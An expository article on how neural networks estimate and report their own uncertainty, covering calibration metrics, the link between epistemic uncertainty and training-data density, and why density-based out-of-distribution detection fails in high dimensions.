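# Training neural networks to report their own uncertainty

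## What it means for a network to report its uncertainty

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Trustworthy and untrustworthy outputs can look alike. Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning that tries to distinguish them, usually by giving each output a number that indicates how much to trust it. Engineers can get that number by examining a finished network from the outside, or they can train the network to produce it along with the output.

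A network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A toy network might have a few dozen weights, while a large language model has billions. A training point is an input paired with the output recorded as correct, such as a photograph and the label "cat". The network's output for an input is its prediction. A loss function compares the prediction with the recorded output and returns a number, the loss, which is larger the more the two differ. Training computes the loss on some training points, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

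A network learns to produce outputs that lower its loss. Squared error, the usual loss for predicting a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, measures only how far the predicted value is from the true one. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that giving an accurate error bar does not lower this loss.

Classifiers already output probabilities, but these can be a poor measure of uncertainty. A classifier of cats and dogs ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of showing such a network a picture of a bird. The network will very likely not output 50% cat and 50% dog. The bird's features fit "cat" badly, but they may fit "dog" even worse, in which case most of the probability goes to "cat".

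### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice) is noise in the outcome that more data of the same kind would not remove. For example, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, ten networks trained on a long record of its tosses to predict the next one will all predict heads, because heads is more likely. They will be wrong 49% of the time, and training them on a million more tosses would not change their agreement or their error rate.

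Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from the network's lack of knowledge. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat. It fails on many cats, and training it on more pictures of cats would fix this. The words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than their use in machine learning, where they became popular after work by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017, according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024).

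The standard way to put the two on one scale uses entropy, which measures the unpredictability of an outcome in bits: 1 for a fair coin, 0 for a certainty. For a collection of networks, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the decomposition as

total (entropy of the averaged prediction) = aleatoric (average entropy of the separate predictions) + epistemic (what is left over, which measures disagreement).

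Suppose the ten networks output probabilities instead of bets. For the familiar coin, each outputs 0.51, so the average is also 0.51. The entropy of the average and the entropy of each prediction are both 0.9997 bits. Because they are equal, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. Suppose the networks are then given a bent coin unlike any in the record, and five output 0.98 for heads while the other five output 0.02. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.14 bits. The remaining 0.86 bits are epistemic. Someone who saw only the averages, 0.51 and 0.5, would not know that the two cases involve different kinds of uncertainty.

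The formula measures disagreement between networks, so the epistemic term is always zero for a single network. The formula therefore counts all of that network's uncertainty as noise, including uncertainty about things it has not learned. Lin and colleagues raise this problem for language models, which companies normally deploy as one network.

The split between the two kinds of uncertainty is also less firm than their names suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that even a coin toss becomes predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. What counts as noise therefore depends on the model. Measuring something extra about each input can likewise make what looked like noise predictable.

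Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would reduce, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition can contradict the formula above. In Young's example, every training input is of kind A, whose labels are fair coin flips, while the test input is of kind B, whose label is a fixed but unknown bit. The formula classes the uncertainty about B as wholly epistemic, yet no amount of A data reduces it, and one labelled example of B removes it. The definition still works if "more data" means data from the right place. For most purposes, that means data near the input in question, since epistemic uncertainty should be low where training points are dense and high where they are sparse.

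### Trained reports and outside analysis

A trained report is an uncertainty estimate that a network learns to output during training. A small prediction network may output an error bar alongside its predicted value, and a language model may include a phrase such as "80% sure" in its answer. An outside analysis is an uncertainty estimate that a separate procedure computes from one or more trained networks.

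Gawlikowski and colleagues made a similar distinction among methods that run one network once per input. "Internal" methods build the uncertainty estimate into the network, which changes its training and can change its predictions, so applying one to an existing network requires retraining it. "External" methods add a component to a finished network and leave its predictions unchanged.

Five outside tools recur in this literature:

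- An ensemble is a set of networks, often five, that engineers train separately on the same task from different random starting weights, taking their disagreement as the estimate.
- Dropout sampling runs one network many times on the same input, switching off a random selection of its internal units on each run, and measures how much the outputs vary.
- Bayesian approximations replace the single trained value of each weight with a distribution over the values that the data leave plausible, and average the predictions over that distribution.
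- Rescaling adjusts a finished network's confidence, in the simplest version by dividing its raw scores by one constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on data held out from training.
- A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers fit to a network's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right, as in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which used activations from 3,000 trivia questions.

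Probes also give a reason to think that networks can be trained to report their uncertainty. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes gave better confidence estimates than the models' written ones in all three subject areas tested. The networks therefore contained at least some information about their uncertainty that was missing from their written estimates.

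Some systems are borderline cases. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, kept the answers of the language model Qwen3-14B fixed and trained a separate add-on to estimate whether each one was correct. The estimate was learned through training, but it came from the add-on rather than the network that gave the answers, so it belongs with outside analysis. A model that states a percentage because a prompt asks for one, without being trained to do so, fits neither definition.

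### Scoring a report

A network's confidence reports can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, if a network is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If fewer are right, the network is overconfident, and if more are right, it is underconfident. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether the stated values match those frequencies.

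The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Zero is best. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As Terven and colleagues explain, this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

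The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability. The proof takes one line. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

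p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. The average absolute difference is not lowest when q equals p, though it looks just as reasonable as a score. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.42, while stating 1 gives 0.30, so a network trained on that loss would learn to overstate its confidence. The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Most classifiers already train on it, under the name of cross-entropy.

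Suppose a network answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Here are three reports that it might attach to the same answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on 70 answers (63 right), 0.233 on 30 (7 right) | 0 | 0.117 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 on the same 70, 0.6 on the same 30 | 0.173 | 0.163 | 0.83 |

The constant report is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the errors. The second report is also calibrated, since 63 of its 70 high-confidence answers are right (90%), as are 7 of its 30 low-confidence answers (23.3%), and it helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 63 × 23 = 1,449 of them, the two tie in 602, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 49. AUROC counts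 each tie as half, so it is (1,449 + 301) / 2,100 = 0.83. The third report ranks the answers in the same order, so its AUROC is the same, but its confidences are all too high.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how the Brier score combines the two properties. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a constant set by the overall share of right answers. That constant is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three reports. The first report has no penalty or credit, so its score is 0.21. The second has a credit of 0.093, which lowers its score to 0.117. The third has the same credit and a penalty of 0.046.

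The value of ECE depends on the bins. Suppose a network reports 0.6 confidence on the 70 answers it mostly gets right and 0.933 on the 30 it mostly gets wrong. Its average confidence is 0.7, which matches its accuracy, so ECE with a single bin is 0. With two bins that separate the groups, ECE is 0.42. Real cases are milder, but Lin and colleagues note that the choice of bins can change which method scores best.

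### What the reports are for

The most direct use of reported uncertainty is deciding when to abstain. Terven and colleagues score a right answer at 1 − τ, a wrong one at −τ and an abstention at 0, where τ is a threshold that the user sets according to how harmful errors are. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds τ. At τ = 0.85, the constant report in the table leads to abstention on every question and a total of 0, while the second report leads to 70 answers and a total of 63 × 0.15 − 7 × 0.85 = 3.5. Miscalibration lowers the expected score when the threshold falls between the stated and true probabilities of being right. At τ = 0.5, for example, the third report leads to giving the 30 poor answers as well, which loses 8 points.

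A model's decisions to abstain can be no better than the confidence they are based on. In tests on Gemma 3 27B, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that information about correctness in the model's activations did not help predict when it would abstain, beyond what two measures of confidence already predicted. One of those measures had an AUROC of only 0.62.

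A system can also ask for help when it is uncertain. It should ask the user if the request is ambiguous, but if it is missing a fact, it should search for it or hand the task over to someone who knows. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instructs an agent, a language model that takes actions step by step, to rate from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open and to ask for clarification when the rating reaches a set threshold.

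The same distinction matters when choosing what data to collect. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn that a program requesting labels wherever total uncertainty is highest will spend its budget on inputs that are merely noisy. Such a program would keep tossing the 51% coin and neglect the bent one.

A more speculative use is to estimate uncertainty about a network's internal concepts. Training may give a network an internal feature that tracks "dog" or "a good outcome for the patient" across the training examples. If an engineer then searches for the input that activates the feature most strongly, the search can easily reach inputs for which the feature no longer tracks that concept. An estimate of uncertainty about the feature could show where this starts to happen. ECE, AUROC and the Brier score are of limited help in checking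 such an estimate, because all three need recorded right answers, which may not exist for those inputs.

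## How uncertainty depends on nearby training points

Williams, Qazaz and colleagues (1995), in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, derived how fast a model's epistemic uncertainty about an input shrinks as nearby training points accumulate, for models simple enough to solve exactly. They started from a prior, a distribution over the weights that seem plausible before any data arrive, and used the training data to narrow it. Epistemic uncertainty is then the variance (average squared distance from the mean) of the predictions that the remaining weights give for an input. Adding the variance of the noise gives the total predictive variance.

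The simplest case is a model that divides the input space into bins and predicts one value for each. For example, it might divide a map into squares and estimate a single temperature for each square. A thermometer reading would then change only the estimate for the square it was taken in.

Precision is one divided by variance, and the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up. If the prior variance is 1/α, the prior contributes a precision of α. If the noise variance is 1/β, each reading contributes β. After n readings in a square, the variance due to ignorance is therefore

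1 / (α + βn).

With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, α is 1 and β is 25.

| Readings in the square | Variance due to ignorance | Noise as a share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.038 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.0099 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 99% |

The first reading in a square removes 96% of the variance due to ignorance. After n readings, that variance is close to 0.04/n, the usual variance for the average of n noisy measurements. Readings in other squares have no effect, so the variance in an empty square stays at 1 even if the next square has a million readings.

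### From bins to smooth functions

Most models carry information from one place to another. Williams and colleagues studied models of the form

y(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x),

where the φ's are fixed functions, such as overlapping bumps, and training sets only the weights w. A training point under one bump changes that bump's weight, and so changes the prediction everywhere the bump reaches.

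How far the effect extends depends on the prior covariance C(x, x′), which measures how strongly the function's values at x and x′ vary together under the prior. With a single training point at x₁, the variance due to ignorance at x is

C(x, x) − C(x, x₁)² / (C(x₁, x₁) + 1/β).

A common choice of covariance is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two inputs and ℓ is a fixed length. With the same noise as before, the variance at the training point itself is 0.038, as in the bin. It rises to 0.25 at a distance of ℓ/2, 0.65 at ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ, where the training point has almost no influence. An input that has zero covariance with every training point keeps its full prior variance.

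At a training point, the variance due to ignorance is below the noise variance, however wide the prior. Adding data never raises this variance at any input, because each new point adds a term to the precision matrix (the many-weight version of α + βn) that cannot reduce the precision of any combination of weights. An upper bound calculated from one training point therefore still holds for the full training set.

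### The inverse relation with density

Where data are plentiful, the results for smooth functions come to resemble the bin example. The model's prediction at x is a weighted sum of the recorded outputs, with most of the weight on training points close to x. Williams and colleagues showed that the variance due to ignorance is then approximately

(1/β) / (N p(x) V(x)).

Here N is the number of training points, and p(x) is their density at x, the fraction of them per unit of volume. V(x) is the volume around x over which the model effectively averages the recorded outputs, so N p(x) V(x) is roughly the number of points in the average. For example, if 1,000 training points have a density of 0.5 per unit length at x and the model averages over a length of 0.2, about 100 points contribute. The variance is then 0.04/100 = 0.0004, the same as in the last row of the table.

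A more flexible model averages over a smaller volume V(x), so it has more variance to remove with the same data. Averaged over the training points, the variance due to ignorance equals the noise variance times γ/N, where N is the number of training points and γ is the effective number of weights, which cannot exceed the actual number.

To test the relation, Williams and colleagues drew one-dimensional inputs from a density with two peaks. They trained three models on 1,000 points each. Every model had a constant term and 16 fixed functions, which were bumps in the first model, S-shaped curves in the second and polynomials in the third. They also trained a neural network with two hidden units on 200 noisy values of a sine curve. In all four cases, one divided by the variance closely matched the shape of the density.

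The match was best where data were dense. In sparse regions, the models with fixed functions averaged outputs from a wide range of inputs, using weights that oscillated between positive and negative. This wide range violates the derivation's assumption that the averaging region is narrow compared with the distance over which the density changes.

A later experiment on images shows a similar dependence. In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) trained a network to estimate the strength of a bright spot in a noisy image of 40 by 40 pixels. Half of the 10,000 training images had no spot. Epistemic uncertainty was low for images with faint spots or none, because they all look much alike. Images with spots of medium strength vary the most, since the spot is clearly visible and can be in many places,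 so each has fewer close matches in the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty was highest for images with faint spots or none, because noise makes the spot's strength hard to determine.

### Where density and error part ways

The inverse relation is most accurate in dense regions, where it least affects the total error bar. With 100 readings in a square, ignorance accounts for only 1% of the variance, so doubling the number of readings would barely change the error bar. The relation is more useful for deciding where to collect data than for predicting the size of errors in well-covered regions.

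The formula also does not use the recorded outputs. Suppose four thermometers in one square read 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and four in another read −3, 0, 5 and 8. With the noise variance fixed at 0.04, the variance due to ignorance is 0.0099 in both squares. The second set of readings is strong evidence that the assumed noise variance is wrong in that square, but the calculation does not use this evidence.

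Williams and colleagues pointed out a related problem with assuming the same noise everywhere. Suppose a training set has many points in one region and a single point in another. The dense region determines the noise estimate, which may be small. The total variance at the isolated point is then less than twice that estimate, so the model is highly confident there based on one measurement. If the noise level could vary with the input, one point would be too little evidence that the noise there is small, and the error bar should be much larger.

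Density also doesn't reflect how complicated the true function is or whether the model can represent it. Suppose the temperature rises steadily from 0 to 1 across a square with 100 evenly spread readings. The model still predicts one constant, about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.02 due to ignorance. At the coldest and warmest edges it is wrong by about 0.5, and more readings would not reduce that error. Williams and colleagues exclude this kind of error by assuming the model has the right form. A definition of uncertainty based on prediction error would include it.

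A model can also be confident and right far from its data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) describes a model that allows only two possible functions, which differ at every input. Data from a small region can rule one out, which removes the epistemic uncertainty everywhere, including far from the data. This confidence is justified if one of the two functions really is correct. Uncertainty grows with distance from the data only if the prior allows functions that agree on the data to differ elsewhere.

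### What counts as near for a network

In a neural network, the weights affect the output in more complicated ways than in the models above, but a similar formula holds approximately. If the plausible weights form a bell-shaped distribution around the trained ones, the variance due to ignorance is

g(x)ᵀA⁻¹g(x).

The vector g(x) lists how much the output for x changes when each weight changes slightly. The matrix A is the precision of the weights, with one contribution from the prior and one from each training point. A training point mainly constrains the combinations of weights that affect its output. If the output for x depends on the same combinations, the variance at x is low. In this sense, two inputs are near each other when the same weights affect both outputs in the same proportions.

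Even in a model with two weights, a training point can reduce uncertainty more at a distant input than at a closer one. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the model is trained on the single input (1, 0) with a noise variance of 0.04. The training point narrows the estimate of w₁ but provides no information about w₂. The output's variance therefore falls from 9 to 0.35 at (3, 0), which is 2 units from the training point, but stays at 1 at (0, 1), which is only 1.4 units away.

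In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a measure of similarity. This is how much the output for one input would change if a training step changed the output for another. The normalized measure is the cosine of the angle between the two g vectors, which in the example is 1 for (1, 0) and (3, 0), and 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum of an input's similarities to all training points estimates how many neighbours it has.

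One experiment tested several ways of counting neighbours on networks that had to predict a sine wave. As the wave's frequency rose, with the number of training points fixed, the number of neighbours fell in inverse proportion, because the network had to treat more of the inputs differently. The count therefore reflects how complicated the learned function is, unlike the density of the raw inputs.

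The same paper describes a network that learned to align satellite images with maps of buildings. The training maps were badly aligned, with a median error of 18 pixels, but three rounds of training and correction reduced this to 3.5 pixels. Charpiat and colleagues explain the improvement as averaging over similar examples, whose alignment errors partly cancel. They estimated that averaging reduces the noise to about 2% of its original level, as it would with 2,500 identical inputs whose errors were independent. Predictions also differed from the average prediction for their neighbours by 4.4 pixels on average, which is close to the remaining error. Most of that error therefore appears to have come from something other than a shortage of neighbours.

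A network's design affects which inputs share weights, and therefore its uncertainty away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, for which the Bayesian calculation can be exact. The prior covariance in these networks depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies. For the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the covariance for two inputs depends on their lengths and the angle between them, whereas exp(−d²/2ℓ²) depends only on the distance between them.

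On data from two clusters, several common designs of infinitely wide networks gave uncertainty that did not follow the density of the inputs, and networks of ordinary width behaved consistently with them. The calculations for the infinitely wide networks were exact, so a better approximation to Bayesian inference would not have fixed the problem. D'Angelo and Henning also argue that when prior knowledge helps a network generalize beyond its data, it can lower the network's uncertainty there, which makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

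In the thesis chapter *Uncertainty Quality* (2016), Yarin Gal used dropout sampling to estimate the uncertainty of networks trained on part of a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The networks had to extrapolate the rest of the record, and none captured the yearly cycle. Uncertainty kept growing with distance from the data in networks with ReLU units, but levelled off in networks with tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1. Both kinds of network had the same training points, so the difference came from their design.

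### Building density into the network

*Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (Park and Blei, 2024) proposes requiring the variance of a model's prediction to be proportional to the energy of the input. The energy E(x) is the negative logarithm of the input's estimated density, up to a constant, so improbable inputs have high energy.

The proposal comes from Bayesian linear regression, which already meets the criterion. With N training points and noise variance 1/β, the total variance of a prediction is

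1/β + (2/βN) E(x), where E(x) = ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x.

The matrix Σ is essentially the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs, plus a small contribution from the prior, so E(x) is the energy of a bell-shaped density centred on zero.

This relation differs from the one Williams and colleagues found. For a bell-shaped density in one dimension, an input three standard deviations from the centre has nine times the energy of an input one standard deviation away, but its density is 55 times lower. A single bell curve can also describe the data poorly. If the training inputs form two groups on either side of zero, the energy is lowest at zero, in the middle of the gap. Stacking several layers can avoid this problem, because the energy in later layers depends on the network's internal activations instead of the raw input.

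Park and Blei's density uncertainty layer adds random noise to the output of an ordinary layer. If h is the vector of activations entering the layer, each unit computes

w·h + ε√E(h) + η,

where ε and η are random numbers with mean zero. The noise is larger when h is improbable under a density model that the layer learns during training. Training also adjusts the variances of ε and η for each unit. To make a prediction, the engineer runs the network several times and averages the results, and the spread between runs reflects the uncertainty. The method thus builds uncertainty into training, but the network does not output the estimate directly in one run.

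In a one-dimensional test, the training inputs lay between −4 and −2 or between 2 and 4. Park and Blei's network was more uncertain in the gap between these ranges than near the data. The uncertainty from the other methods they tried, including dropout sampling and several Bayesian approximations, either collapsed in the gap or stayed flat.

They also tested the layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The table compares the layers' expected calibration error with the lowest error among the other methods, averaged over three training runs. The wide network is much larger than the small one.

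| Test | Density layers | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 0.029 | 0.032 |

Calibration improved greatly for the small network but only slightly for the wide one. The wide network's logarithmic score did improve clearly, from 0.756 to 0.684 on CIFAR-100, and its accuracy rose from 81.1% to 82.3%. On nine regression datasets, density layers had the best logarithmic score and the lowest error on six, though results varied widely between splits of the smaller datasets. Park and Blei did not compare their method with ensembles.

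Their test on unfamiliar inputs provides weaker support for the criterion. They showed the small networks photographs of house numbers and measured how well each method separated these from the familiar kind of photograph. After training on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.80 for density layers and 0.68 for the best alternative. After training on CIFAR-10, it was 0.89 against 0.88, a gap well within the variation between runs. But the density layers were scored by how far the energy in one late layer differed from its usual value, in either direction, rather than by the variance of the prediction. The other methods used the highest class probability. The test therefore shows that the learned density model can help detect unfamiliar images, but it doesn't show that the predictive variance can.

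Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, later used the criterion to score networks. They trained networks to predict molecular properties, with a Bayesian treatment of the final layer only. Their score measures how much a network's uncertainty depends on the density of its features. It does not show the direction, so they checked on maps of the data that uncertainty was higher where density was lower.

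Their results complicate the claim that more data narrow the range of plausible weights. As they increased the training data from 1% to 20% of the available set, the average standard deviation of the final-layer weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, but the predictions became less uncertain. Williams and colleagues' proof assumes that the functions φ are fixed, whereas these networks also learned the features that enter the final layer. The variance of a prediction is approximately the sum of zᵢ²σᵢ², where zᵢ is the i-th feature and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its weight, so it can fall while the σᵢ rise if the features become small enough.

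For example, two features of 1 whose weights each have a standard deviation of 0.05 give a variance of 0.005. Features of 1.4 and 0.05 whose weights have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.2 give a variance of only 0.0009, even though the average standard deviation rises to 0.11. Choi and colleagues found that extra data produced this kind of shift towards features with well-determined weights.

They then added a loss term that rewards the shift. The networks' uncertainty became more dependent on density, but their prediction error and calibration error barely changed. Choi and colleagues warn that error is not necessarily large where density is low, and that networks can still make systematic errors where it is high.

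Other methods combine density with a separate estimate of error. *Density-Regression* (2024) trains a network to predict a value and an error bar, fits a density model to the network's features, then retrains the output layer with that density as an extra input. *LOCUS* (2026), which computes an upper bound on a predictor's loss for each input, uses the distance to the k-th nearest training point (for example, k = 50). A larger distance means a lower local density and leads to a more conservative bound. For inputs such as images, it can measure distances between activations in the network's second-to-last layer, because distances between raw inputs are hard to interpret in many dimensions.

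## Why nearness is hard to measure in high-dimensional inputs

The map of thermometer readings has two dimensions. Dividing each into ten bins gives 100 squares, and a few thousand readings can put several in every square. With ten bins per dimension, an input with d dimensions has 10ᵈ cells. A colour photograph in CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, so the 50,000 training photographs leave nearly all of the 10³⁰⁷² cells empty. Almost every new photograph falls in an empty cell, whether or not it shows a familiar kind of object.

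Text has the same problem. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens, so most new passages of that length, even ordinary ones, match nothing in the training data.

In high dimensions, a cell large enough to contain even a small fraction of the data is no longer local. If points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 in 100 dimensions, a smaller cube needs sides of 0.955 to contain 1% of them, so this "neighbourhood" covers nearly the whole range of every coordinate. Koski makes a similar calculation in *Curse of Dimensionality* for the largest ball that fits inside the cube. The ball contains 79% of the points in two dimensions, about one in 400 in 10 dimensions, and one in 41 million in 20 dimensions.

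### How slowly density estimates improve

The simplest density estimate counts the training points in a small cube of side h around the input, then divides by nhᵈ, where n is the number of training points. A large cube takes in places where the density differs from its value at the centre, which for a smooth density causes an error of about h². A small cube contains few points, so the count varies by chance, with a variance of about 1/(nhᵈ). Leaving out constants, the expected squared error is

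h⁴ + 1/(nhᵈ).

The best h is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), and the typical error then shrinks as

n^(−2/(d+4)).

This is the standard rate for densities with bounded curvature, and no estimator converges faster for all such densities. If the density has β bounded derivatives, the rate is n^(−β/(2β+d)), so extra smoothness speeds up convergence, but convergence still slows as the dimension d grows.

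| Dimensions | Training points needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 times as many |
| 2 | 8 times |
| 10 | 128 times |
| 20 | 4,096 times |
| 100 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times |

### Why distances become alike

Measuring the distance to the nearest training points avoids having to choose a cell size. But in many dimensions, an input's distances to the training points can be nearly equal. Suppose each input has 100 independent coordinates drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In each coordinate, the squared difference between two random inputs has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. Over all 100, the squared distance has a mean of 200 and a variance of 800, so its standard deviation is about 28, or 14% of the mean. With a million coordinates, the mean would be two million and the standard deviation only about 0.14% of that.

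Koski proves a general version of this result, which Kevin Beyer and colleagues published in 1999. For a fixed number of random points, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1 as the dimension grows. Strings of bits behave the same way. More than 99.8% of random 10,000-bit strings differ from any given string in 4,840 to 5,160 places.

Small differences in distance would still be useful if they reflected something relevant, but variation in irrelevant coordinates can obscure them. Suppose only the first of the 100 coordinates affects the right answer, and a new input is shifted by 3 in that coordinate. This shift is large, since few training points lie that far out, but it adds only 9, on average, to the squared distance from a training point, a third of the usual variation of 28. Along the first coordinate alone, squared distances are typically about 2, so the extra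 9 stands out.

The table shows the AUROC for telling shifted inputs from unshifted ones by their squared distance from the training data.

| Coordinates used | Distance to one random training point | Average distance to all training points |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| First only | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Averaging over the training points removes their random variation, but random variation in the new input's other 99 coordinates still obscures the shift. Ignoring those coordinates when measuring distance helps much more than averaging does.

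### Density models that preferred unfamiliar images

Neural networks can estimate the density of images much better than counting can, because they learn regularities such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels. Some researchers therefore proposed using a density model to filter out low-density inputs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that this could fail badly.

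"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports tests of Glow, a density model, after training on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN averaged 2.389. A lower number means a higher density. Over 3,072 dimensions, that gap corresponds to a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for the house numbers, which the model had not been trained on. Two other kinds of density model behaved similarly, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers did not have this problem and gave them a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

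Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to pixel variance. House-number photographs have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs, but their pixels vary less, so they lie closer to the middle of the distribution. Making images greyer, which moves their pixels towards the middle, raised their density, and images of a single colour had the highest density.

In high dimensions, the region where density is highest can contain very few images. With 100 standard normal coordinates, the density at the origin is e⁵⁰ times its value at a typical point, but random points almost never fall near the origin because their squared length is about 100, give or take 14. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) argues that familiar inputs should have a typical density rather than a high one. Its test rejects inputs whose density is unusually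 high or unusually low.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can give unfamiliar images a high density yet never generate them. Probability is density times volume. Suppose a model places one millionth of its probability on an interval of length 10⁻⁹ and spreads the rest over an interval of length 1. The density in the tiny interval is 1,000 times higher, but only one sample in a million falls there. Simple images can occupy such thin regions because they vary in fewer ways. The paper's fix is to accept an input only if its density is high and the model's distribution around it extends in enough directions.

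Researchers still dispute these explanations. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, note that others blame errors in the fitted models, or the large influence of low-level features that different image collections share. Bomatter and colleagues found that the original failure persists in a more modern density model. They also compared several repairs, including one that adjusts the density for how much a file format can compress the image. The table gives AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits.

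| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | CelebA against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.179 |
| Typical density | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.656 |
| Density corrected for compression | 0.782 | 0.615 | 0.077 |
| Noise test | 0.946 | 0.671 | 0.986 |

Bomatter and colleagues propose the noise test. Their density model turns random noise into images through an invertible process, so it can also turn an image back into noise. A familiar image should give 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The test checks whether the numbers follow that distribution and whether they are correlated. Having many dimensions helps here because a single image supplies thousands of numbers to test. Even so, the test separates CIFAR-10 from portraits only moderately well, and it wrongly flags some familiar images with large plain backgrounds.

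### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a density score could fail even if the model were exact. A change of coordinates stretches some volumes and shrinks others, which changes the density in them. In one dimension, if z = f(x) for an invertible function f, the density of z is

p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The table gives the density of the same two inputs in three coordinate systems.

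| Coordinate | Density where x = 0.1 | Density where x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

Each coordinate can be calculated from the others, so all three contain the same information. Yet 0.1 looks unusual in the first coordinate, the two inputs look equally ordinary in the second, and 0.9 looks unusual in the third. Low density alone therefore cannot define novelty.

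Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, an invertible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. In two or more dimensions, a change can even swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The argument also applies to the test for typical density, and it holds even after irrelevant dimensions have been removed, because the remaining ones can be stretched too.

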